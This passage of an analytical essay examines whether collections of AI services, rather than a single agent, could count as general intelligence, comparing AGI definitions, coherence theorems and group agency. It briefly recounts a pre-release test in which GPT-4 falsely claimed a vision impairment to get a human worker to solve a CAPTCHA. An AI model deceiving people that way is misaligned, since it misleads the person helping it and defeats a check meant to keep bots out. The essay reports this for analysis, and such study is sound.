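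A better test is to replace people with AI instead of removing them. If both people and AI can fill the roles, an AI should be able to take over the staff's work. Anthropic came close to running this test in August 2026, when a team of its Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them.

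The two projects show that people don't have to supervise every large proof as closely as Axiom's staff did. They involved different theorems and different software, so we can't tell from them how Axiom's agents would have managed alone. But Axiom's agents may have needed help because of something specific to them and that proof, rather than a limit on what a network of machines can do.

### Are the users part of the system?

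Even in the Fermat project, a person supplied one line. Whether that person counts as part of the intelligent system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A boundary that includes people makes it too easy to call a network generally intelligent, because its human members are generally intelligent already. A woman with a notebook is generally intelligent, for example, but the notebook adds very little.

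Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that human participation arguably "trivializes" the idea of patchwork AGI. They judge a case by how much the people do and decide. If a network of agents hired a chemist to run one experiment, but set the objectives and coordinated the work itself, they would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. The Axiom project would not qualify even if its subject were broader, because people set the objective and reorganised the work when it stalled.

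Their standard fits awkwardly with another part of their paper, which describes AGI as a mature economy of agents in which people's main role is "orchestration and verification". If people do the orchestrating, the agents are not solely responsible for coordination. It is also unclear whether the network must set its final goals or only its subgoals. If it only has to choose subgoals, a network that works on a client's request could pass. If it must also choose its final goals, the standard is close to Jaeger's, and a collection of services that took its goals from people would fail however capable it was.

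Drexler distinguishes between human participation, guidance and monitoring, and argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop. This distinction also helps in deciding which people belong to the network. A couple who ask an architect for a three-bedroom house are her clients, but if they keep redrawing the staircase, they are doing some of the architecture. The person who typed the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was a client, since anyone could have supplied that line and the agents would have done the same work. Lyons and Solomon were contributors, because their knowledge of group theory affected how the proof went.

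Judging results is harder to classify. A client who accepts or rejects a finished house has not designed it. But if a program typed random pages and a reader only picked out the good ones, the reader would be doing all the intelligent work.

A person who picks one option out of $N$ contributes at most $\log_2 N$ bits to the answer. Someone who picks one of eight designs supplies at most three bits, and the rest of the design comes from whoever drew it. A page of 2,000 characters, with 30 possible characters in each position, contains almost 10,000 bits, and a reader who picks that page out from random pages has to supply all of them. But this measures how much a person specified, not how much thought the choice took. A jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty is a single bit, but reaching it may take weeks of careful reasoning.

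This kind of judgement is unusually easy to delegate in mathematics, because Lean checks the reasoning and people only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. A town that asks a network of agents for a housing plan has no such checker. The plan is almost entirely the agents' work if the town's planners approve the first draft after a quick look. But if the planners reject nine drafts and explain each time what the agents have misunderstood about the town, much of the intelligence in the tenth comes from the planners.

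## Do definitions of general intelligence require an agent?

Whether the town's network of agents is generally intelligent also depends on the definition. Researchers have published dozens of definitions and disagree about whether a general intelligence has to be an agent.

### A score for anything that acts

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence refers to an agent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence, which they then turned into a formula: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

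In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

Let $\pi$ be the agent and $\mu$ an environment. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's score is

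$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where the sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. No program can calculate $K$ exactly, which makes this a definition and not a practical test.

Suppose there are only three environments, a coin game, a maze and chess, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Three specialists each earn the full reward in a different environment and nothing in the other two. A perfect coordinator recognises the environment and hands it to the right specialist.

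| System | Coin game (1/2) | Maze (1/4) | Chess (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best specialist alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One system that earns 0.8 everywhere | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Three specialists and the coordinator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The collection gets the highest score, although none of the specialists is general. The formula depends only on the actions, so it makes no difference whether one program or a thousand produce them.

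The result depends heavily on how reliably the coordinator picks the right specialist. If it does so with probability $p$, and a wrong choice scores zero, the collection scores $0.875p$, which is less than the single system's score when $p$ is below 0.8. The full formula also covers infinitely many environments, so no fixed set of specialists could do well in all of them, and at least one part of the collection has to learn.

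Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with separate algorithms for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, yet be almost useless at anything else. They criticise a single program, the chess computer Deep Blue, for the same reason. On their measure of intelligence, it would score lower than a very simple program that just records which actions have led to rewards, because the simple program can learn a little in almost any environment. They object to narrowness, so their criticism would not apply to a collection that can develop new services.

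### What "agent" means in the formula

Formally, an agent is any rule that takes the history so far and produces the next action. It could be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, or a program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ whatever happens. The program isn't trying to bring anything about, so it is not an agent even in the broad sense, but it would still get a score, though a low one.

Legg and Hutter's definition requires a goal, but the goal can come from outside the agent. They considered building a goal into each agent, but this would have limited the agent to that goal, so they use reward instead. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it, much as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog either to sit or to fetch. They also allow that something might be intelligent without any objective, but add that its intelligence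 would then be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

Legg and Hutter's definition does require action over time. In one of their examples, a player at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, the player slides down for a reward so large that the two turns earn more than five times as much as resting twice. A system that considers only the next reward will never climb. Legg and Hutter prefer such environments to tests of pure prediction, such as finding the next letter in the series a, d, g, j. They argue that succeeding in the real world requires being more than "an insightful spectator".

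A high-scoring collection therefore has to contain an agent in the broad sense, at least while each game lasts. This is true even if the service that chooses moves has no memory and is sent the complete history before every move. Another program then has to store the history and keep requesting moves, and that program and the service together select actions over time.

Legg and Hutter also discuss a definition close to Drexler's, the psychologist H. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity". They think it leaves out time. Solving a hard problem at once may only show experience, and solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of answers. They therefore care about how quickly a system learns, and their formula lowers its score for rewards it misses while learning. A collection of AI services that needs three weeks to train a new service would miss the rewards it could have earned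 in that time.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that this compares how much data a system and a person need, not how well each performs in the end. A collection of AI services that needs thousands of sentences to build a translator would rate below a person who learns the language from far fewer, even if the collection's translations were eventually better. This is probably the hardest definition for Drexler's original proposal to meet, but the difficulty has nothing to do with agency, since an agent that learned just as slowly would rate no higher.

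### Autonomy at work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" could include a collection of AI services. The word "autonomous" is harder to interpret, because it could mean working without close supervision or choosing one's own goals.

The comparison with human workers supports the first reading. A bookkeeper may work for months without anyone approving her entries, but the accounts are still her employer's. On this reading, comprehensive AI services could qualify if a coordinator ran whole projects with little help. A collection of tools could not qualify, even if its advice were always better than a human expert's, because people would still have to carry it out.

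Aguilera Briones rates definitions partly by how clearly they state whether AGI must set its own goals. He gives the charter a middling mark because he thinks readers have to infer its position from the comparison with workers. The charter uses the word "autonomous" but doesn't specify how much supervision it allows. He also objects that economic value isn't a cognitive property, since a machine can replace a worker just because it is cheaper. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Definition of AGI* about a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to treat $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI. They note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

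Definitions of "artificial general intelligence" have differed on autonomy since the term's early days. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. His definition includes systems being "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, which suggests a tool that people use. In 2001 Shane Legg independently suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title, and the definition in Goertzel's book includes "autonomous self-control".

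Even definitions that explicitly require autonomy need not require a system to have its own goals. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets minimum scores for both autonomy and generality. Its lowest level covers scripted office automation, such as a program that copies figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, and requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on the scripted tasks. That threshold makes sense if autonomy means finishing a job without help rather than deciding which jobs are worth doing.

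Many informal tests also require action. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A collection of AI services could pass if it included a robot, but not if it only gave instructions. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Of these, office politics best supports the view that general intelligence needs its own goals. A machine could plot on behalf of a manager, but people who play office politics usually want something for themselves.

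### Separate scales

Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring ability and autonomy separately. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the median of these adults, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 at "emerging", the level below "competent". Each level has a narrow and a general version, and AlphaGo, which plays only Go, was a narrow virtuoso.

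*Defining AI Agents* explains that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. Under their definition, a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Drexler's collection of AI services could therefore qualify, with its development services supplying the new skills.

Autonomy has its own scale, which, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, runs from a tool whose tasks a person fully controls, through a consultant that acts only when asked, to a fully autonomous system. More capable systems make more of these arrangements possible, but people still choose among them. A hospital could use a superhuman system purely as a consultant, and the system would be just as general as if it ran the wards.

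Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions, including these:

| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four systems, but it is less general than the chatbot, which waits for its user before every reply. So a more autonomous system isn't always more general. But none of the four reaches level 4 on generality, where a system can handle most kinds of human cognitive task, so the two qualities could still converge near the top, for example because some tasks take months of unsupervised work.

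Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly mix generality with goal complexity when they write that more general agents can pursue "self-set objectives" across domains. But their highest level of generality requires only that a system can do every human cognitive task, and they put the ability to generate one's own goals at the top of the scale for goal complexity. That seems the better place for it, because counting it under generality too would give a system credit for the same ability twice.

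### Tests borrowed from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, following a theory psychologists developed from more than a century of ability tests. Each area is worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

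Autonomy is not one of the ten areas. The test includes planning as part of reasoning, but it supplies the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues list "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, as a separate kind of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Jaeger treats self-maintenance as a condition of general intelligence, and so would have to reject their definition of AGI.

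A collection of services could meet the definition in "A Definition of AGI", but it might have trouble with memory. The paper warns against "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model that can't learn from last month's conversations may search a database of them instead, which the paper says is no substitute for a memory that changes with experience. The paper doesn't rule out separate parts, since it suggests that long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model. A collection would therefore need a service that learns from experience.

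It is hard to tell from outside whether a system has its own memory or relies on a workaround. One test from Hendrycks and colleagues is whether a system remembers a user's preferences and applies them later without a reminder. If a collection of services did this reliably for years, its users might not care whether it relied on a database. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that such workarounds are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. That is a claim about performance, so longer tests could settle it without anyone inspecting the memory.

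Burnell and colleagues, in a framework developed at Google DeepMind, also use ten abilities, but they more readily accept systems with many parts. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, and point out that the brain has modules too. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems more intelligent when engineers put better software around it, just as a person does with a calculator. To correct for this, they suggest giving the human participants the same tools.

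One of their tests is for prospective memory, the ability to remember a planned action until the right moment, such as buying milk on the next trip to the shop. If the nurse asks for new leaflets whenever the vaccine changes, some part of the collection has to store her request for months. This requires a lasting commitment, but still to her goal. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks.

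### The Start Button

Definitions of general intelligence can leave out agency, but that doesn't show that they should. Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that AI can be general without being an agent.

Calderonio begins with an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, tested GPT-4 before its release. The model needed a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had nudged it twice, but nobody had told it to lie. He asks whether the lie was something GPT-4 did, or just a step in a process that people had started.

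He then imagines a car factory that needs no staff except someone to press a button at the start of each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots redesign the car to work without it and finish building it. Calderonio says the robots haven't decided anything, because they are still carrying out the process the button started. He then makes the factory general, so that it can produce any object the person at the button names. He thinks this factory "surely fits well under the definition of AGI", but it still does nothing until someone presses the button.

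Calderonio considers the objection that people also respond to triggers, such as a woman who wakes up every morning because of her alarm. He answers that she can stay in bed, while the factory can't refuse to start. If engineers programmed it to refuse at random, the refusals would come from the engineers. He also doesn't accept that people delegate work to the factory, since delegation normally involves someone who can accept the task or turn it down.

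The thought experiment shows less about agency than he suggests. The robots that redesign the car choose a series of actions in order to produce a working car, so they are agents in the broad sense, though they have no goal of their own. The button also matters less than it seems to, because the owner could press it once and tell the factory to keep supplying whatever the town runs short of. The factory would then decide every morning what to make, perhaps for decades, while still pursuing the owner's goal.

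The example does help clarify what general intelligence means. If a factory could really make anything, it would be strange to deny that it was general just because someone had to turn it on. But Calderonio stipulates that the factory can make anything, and anyone who thinks some tasks require having your own goals would dispute that. Roli and colleagues, for instance, say a truly general AI would have to find and refine its goals without human intervention.

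### "AGI has arrived"

These differences became more visible in 2026. In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted that recent research papers disagreed and proposed new ways to measure it. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang again declared that AGI had been achieved, this time by Astra (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). TechSpot pointed out that his evidence had changed from the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw to a new model.

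OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought AGI was here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra's results varied widely. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, its score depended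 on the software around it. The evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. This is right if the claim is that Astra itself is AGI. But if a collection can be generally intelligent, the two models' abilities could count together, provided that the models work as one collection and people don't do most of the coordinating.

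### How much of the dispute is about words?

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Breadth | Autonomy | Goals of its own | Could a service collection qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every computable environment | Acts over many turns | Not required | Yes, if it can act over time |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | High | Not mentioned | Yes, if it needs little supervision |
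| Morris and colleagues | Many non-physical tasks | Rated separately | Not required | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognition | Not required | Not required | Yes, if it learns from experience |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten abilities | Not required | Not required | Yes, tested as a whole |
| Chollet | Unfamiliar tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, if it learns from little data |
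| Drexler | Open-ended | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Jaeger; Roli and colleagues | Open-ended | Required | Required | No |

Only the definition in the last row rules out a collection of services that has no goals of its own. The charter rules out collections that need close supervision, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives low scores to collections that can't act over time. Most of these definitions either don't use the word "agent" or use it in a sense that a coordinator with a given goal could satisfy.

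We can test how much of the dispute is verbal by dropping the term "AGI" and seeing what people still disagree about. If a collection of AI services could do every cognitive task without goals of its own, Drexler and Jaeger could agree on everything it did and disagree only about whether to call it AGI. Aguilera Briones gives an example from 2023, when Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. People largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as AGI.

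But Jaeger and Roli also predict that systems without needs will fail at some tasks, such as finding new uses for things, and whether they are right doesn't depend on how general intelligence is defined. Ngo's claim that a collection would lose to a unified agent is likewise about performance. Much of the dispute is about definitions, but that part mainly concerns collections that have already succeeded at every task. Whether anyone could build such a collection is a factual question.

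The label can still matter, because contracts and regulations may depend on it. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition should suit its purpose, and that one that is good for forecasting may be bad for settling a legal claim. He tested the claim that AI had already reached AGI because it outperformed educated adults at many tasks. The claim could pass under a definition based on task performance, but it failed under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers the full range of an educated adult's abilities. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the test shows only that the verdict on the same systems can change with the definition.

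A definition that requires breadth but not autonomy works best for measuring research progress, because researchers want to know what a system can do before anyone decides how much autonomy to give it. Economists who study jobs have more reason to use a definition like OpenAI's, which does require autonomy, because the time people spend supervising AI limits how much labour it saves.

Regulators concerned with safety need separate ratings. A self-driving car can kill someone without being general, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to engineer a pandemic could arrive before AGI. A law that applied only to AI with its own goals might never take effect, however much harm agents did while pursuing goals people gave them. Courts must decide who was responsible, and for that the Start Button is more useful than any measure of intelligence. Calderonio argues, for example, that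 a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is still to blame if it later kills the wrong person, because the commander chose to activate it and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

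## Does a collection of services become an agent when its parts are joined?

Most definitions of general intelligence allow a collection of services to count. But a collection is an alternative to an agent only if it isn't an agent itself, and some AI safety writers think that capable systems will behave like one agent with one goal when they are joined. If these writers are right, Drexler's contrast between services and agents no longer holds once the services are connected.

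### The utility theorem

The argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns anything that chooses between gambles, and it has four conditions:

- The chooser can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good (completeness).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
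- Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse the preference between them (independence).

For any chooser that meets all four conditions, there is a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$.

Suppose a clinic's ordering system prefers a delivery today to one tomorrow, and one tomorrow to one next week. We can give today a utility of 1 and next week a utility of 0. If the system ranks tomorrow equal to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of today and a 30 per cent chance of next week, then tomorrow has a utility of 0.7. The system must therefore prefer tomorrow to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of today and a 40 per cent chance of next week, which has a utility of 0.6.

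Breaking the conditions can be expensive. Someone with circular preferences will pay for one swap after another and end up where he started, which decision theorists call a money pump. Yudkowsky concluded from this that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent", as quoted in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If people could spot such a mistake in a system much more intelligent than they are, the system could presumably spot and correct it too. So a very capable system should look to us like a maximiser of some utility function.

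According to Drexler, informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that one can, or even must, treat a set of rational AI agents as a single agent. He calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak".

### Why joining does not add up to one goal

Drexler first points out that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system violates them only if no utility function could fit its choices. A system that does nothing, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once can't violate them. Neither can a fixed function such as a translator, however much knowledge it encodes, because it has no preferences that could conflict. A service can therefore be extremely intelligent and meet the conditions while pursuing nothing beyond its current task.

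This argument is convincing for a single service but less so for a collection, because a program that repeatedly calls fixed functions can do things that none of them does. In a chess program, for example, one function may only estimate how good a position is, while the program that calls it millions of times chooses moves in order to win.

Drexler next argues that even if every service has a utility function, there is no agreed way to combine them into one for the whole collection. Suppose a service designed to minimise cost gives plan A a utility of 10 and plan B 0, while a service designed to maximise speed gives A 0 and B 8. Adding the utilities favours A, by 10 to 8. But the theorem doesn't fix the unit of measurement, so doubling all the speed service's numbers would describe the same preferences. The sum would then favour B, by 16 to 10.

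An engineer can still choose the weights. She could decide how many pounds an hour is worth and build a coordinator that ranks every plan by the total. She would then have given the collection a common utility function. Drexler's argument shows only that joining the services doesn't create one automatically.

He adds that clients often want services to disagree, as when one criticises another's plan. Rational agents may also obstruct one another, ending up with a result they all like less than another they could have reached, as when two shops cut their prices until neither makes a profit.

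Drexler's last objection, which he considers the most fundamental, is that a client can address the members of a collection separately, for instance by taking one service's proposal to a competitor. Modeling the two services as a single entity assumes that the client can't do this. Separate access is a real difference in structure, and it mainly makes a collection easier to check. It doesn't prove that the collection isn't an agent, because a company may pursue a single strategy even though an auditor can question its accountant and its warehouse manager separately.

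### A vote that goes in circles

A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, as in the voting cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. For example, three services might have to choose between plans A, B and C for delivering vaccines. The cost service ranks them A, B, C, the speed service B, C, A, and the safety service C, A, B. When they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

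| Vote | Cost | Speed | Safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C? | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C or A? | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Each service has a consistent ranking, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would need $u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$, which would make $u(A)$ greater than itself.

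The group is also open to a money pump. If it has booked plan A, a supplier can offer to switch it to C for £10, and two of the three services will vote in favour as long as they value the change at more than £10. The supplier can then offer B for another £10, and then A for another £10, which leaves the group with its original plan and £30 poorer.

Cycles are uncommon. If three services each ranked three plans at random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18, and services built on the same model would probably agree more often than chance. So the example shows that rational parts don't always form a rational whole, but it doesn't show that a particular collection lacks a common goal.

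If most of the services prefer plan A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, the collection has no consistent ranking of the plans. An engineer might want to give it one so that it can choose. She could make the services vote on two plans first and then put the winner against the third. This always produces a decision, but whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the plan. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. If a coordinator always sets the order to reach the same outcome, the collection will start to look like a single agent, although the services still vote.

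### Coherence without goals

The AI researcher Rohin Shah attacked the inference from a different direction. He argued that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because everything maximises one. Take a robot that only twitches at random. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot would do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

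The robot gets full marks at every step, whatever it does. This is like drawing a target round an arrow after it has landed.

The three services that wasted £30 also maximise a function of this kind, one that ranks wasting £30 above everything else they could have done. So whether they have a utility function depends on what the function is allowed to rank, and neither answer shows that a capable system must be a single agent. If it can rank only the three plans, they don't have one, so a group of rational services needn't be a maximiser. If it can rank whole histories, they do have one, but so does a stone, so having one doesn't show that the group is trying to achieve anything.

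*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* broadly agrees with Shah but argues that the issue is more complex than he suggests. Its author has since lost confidence in its two definitions, but stands by its main point. *There are no coherence theorems* objects to an earlier step in the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes choosers that meet its conditions, but doesn't show that anyone has to meet them. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that, but they rest on further assumptions that may be false. For example, if the three services remembered which plans they had abandoned and had a rule against returning to them, they would refuse the third swap and stop losing money without having agreed on a ranking.

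*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but maintains that a system will seem goal-directed when the function is a useful way to predict it. The twitching robot's function is useless for this, because it is just a list of twitches. "It wants to reach the station quickly" is a much shorter description of a self-driving car, and someone could use it to predict thousands of turns. The distinction is sensible, but someone has to observe the collection of services to find out which kind of function fits it, because the theorem doesn't settle this in advance.

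Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still matters as a pressure toward goal-directed behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goals, but examines what happens if systems tend to become more coherent over time. A system with conflicting aims wastes resources, so it or its developers have a reason to remove the conflict. Once the conflict is removed, the system will pursue its remaining aims more consistently.

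Such a pressure acts only on a system that has preferences, and a random twitcher has none. Somebody must also notice the waste. If a clinic pays one bill for the whole vaccine service, it will complain about the missing £30, and the supplier will fix the voting. But if the clinic pays separately for the cost estimate, the timetable and the safety check, each provider has a reason to improve its own service and nobody has a reason to unify them. How people buy and test services may therefore matter more here than how intelligent the services are.

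Training works in a similar way. If developers reward a whole collection for its results, such as whether the vaccines arrived on time, ways of working that go in circles will score badly and disappear, and the collection will come to act to achieve that result. Shah himself expects people to build goal-directed AI, and denies only that a theorem about consistent choice shows they must.

### When a group is an agent

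In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit consider whether groups of people can be agents. Social scientists routinely predict what companies and governments will do by treating them as agents with beliefs and aims. List and Pettit favour whichever explanation is most useful for predicting events and intervening in them, even if a more basic one exists. On that view, the fact that a company is made of people is no reason to deny that it is an agent.

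List's 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* sets three conditions for agency. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on the first in pursuit of the second. List applies these conditions to both AI systems and companies, and compares the questions they raise about who is responsible for what they do. None of the conditions rules out an agent made of separate parts, so a collection of services could meet them.

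But a group has to avoid contradicting itself to be an agent, and voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three services check a vaccine supplier, which should be approved only if it has a licence and its fridges are cold enough.

| Service | Has a licence? | Cold enough? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

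A group that follows the majority on every question will conclude that the supplier meets both conditions but refuse to approve it. It can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and deriving the decision from them. The group then approves the supplier, although two of its three members would have refused. List and Pettit think such cases show how a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, which is one of their reasons for counting some groups as agents in their own right.

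The voting problem that seemed to count against group agents can also explain how they arise. Groups often need procedures to make their decisions consistent, and once a group has them, you can no longer predict what the group will do from what its members would decide separately.

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea counts mechanisms that stop a system from undermining itself as part of agency. A hungry guest at a party wants food from the buffet but also wants his friends' respect, and he has to weigh these aims in a fairly stable way. If he starved himself to impress them and then gorged himself in front of them, he would achieve neither. Shea argues that the more complicated a system's ways of choosing actions are, the more it needs these mechanisms. He treats consistency as a matter of degree, since people are often inconsistent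 too.

A collection doesn't meet this standard just by containing a travel planner, a budget tracker and a health adviser, each with its own aim. If the planner books a red-eye flight to save money and the health adviser cancels it so that the traveller can sleep, the collection has several goals but very little unity. A rule for weighing sleep against money would make it more of an agent.

### Which connections matter

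People often cite shared memory, a lasting objective, feedback and the power to act as features that could turn a collection of services into an agent. An example of a clinic with three services helps to separate these features. One service forecasts how many doses the clinic will need, one compares suppliers and one places orders. At first, staff use each service whenever they like.

A shared file of past orders would improve all three services without making them an agent. Letting them place orders would also do little to make them one, as long as a nurse starts each order. Feedback on how many doses the clinic used would only make the forecasts more accurate.

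Then the clinic adds a coordinator and tells it to keep at least 200 doses in stock. Every morning the coordinator compares the stock with that figure, gets a forecast, picks a supplier and places an order. The next day it checks whether the delivery came, and orders elsewhere if it didn't. The coordinator selects actions over time to bring about an outcome, so it is an agent in the broad sense. Because it directs the rest of the collection towards that outcome, it is reasonable to call the whole collection an agent too, even if each of the other services is still a fixed function.

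The coordinator needs feedback to pursue its objective. Without feedback, it would just follow a timetable, ordering 50 doses on the first of each month whether the fridge was full or empty. Memory is easier to do without, because the coordinator can check the fridge each morning and work out what to do from what is there. The software doesn't need the power to place orders itself. If a nurse approves every order without reading it, the coordinator controls the stock almost as firmly as if it placed the orders.

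The objective doesn't have to be written down anywhere, either. Suppose the clinic has no coordinator. One program orders vaccine whenever the stock falls below 200 doses, and another, written by someone else, sends doses to a neighbouring clinic whenever the stock rises above 300. Together they keep the stock between 200 and 300, although neither program specifies that range. The pair can't plan and is hardly more of an agent than a thermostat, but a much larger collection could acquire aims in the same way, without anyone choosing them.

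Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services to build complex agents, including a unified AGI, and that evolution has already produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors. He therefore regards the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour as "a real concern". He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, and thinks this would give researchers experience with them before anything worse happened. To avoid risky interactions, he recommends research on designing stable and transparent systems and on how emergent agents would behave.

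Joining services can therefore produce an agent, but doesn't always. The resulting agent need not have unlimited ambitions. The coordinator at the clinic, for example, has the goal of having 200 doses in the fridge, not as many as possible.

### Agents that organised themselves

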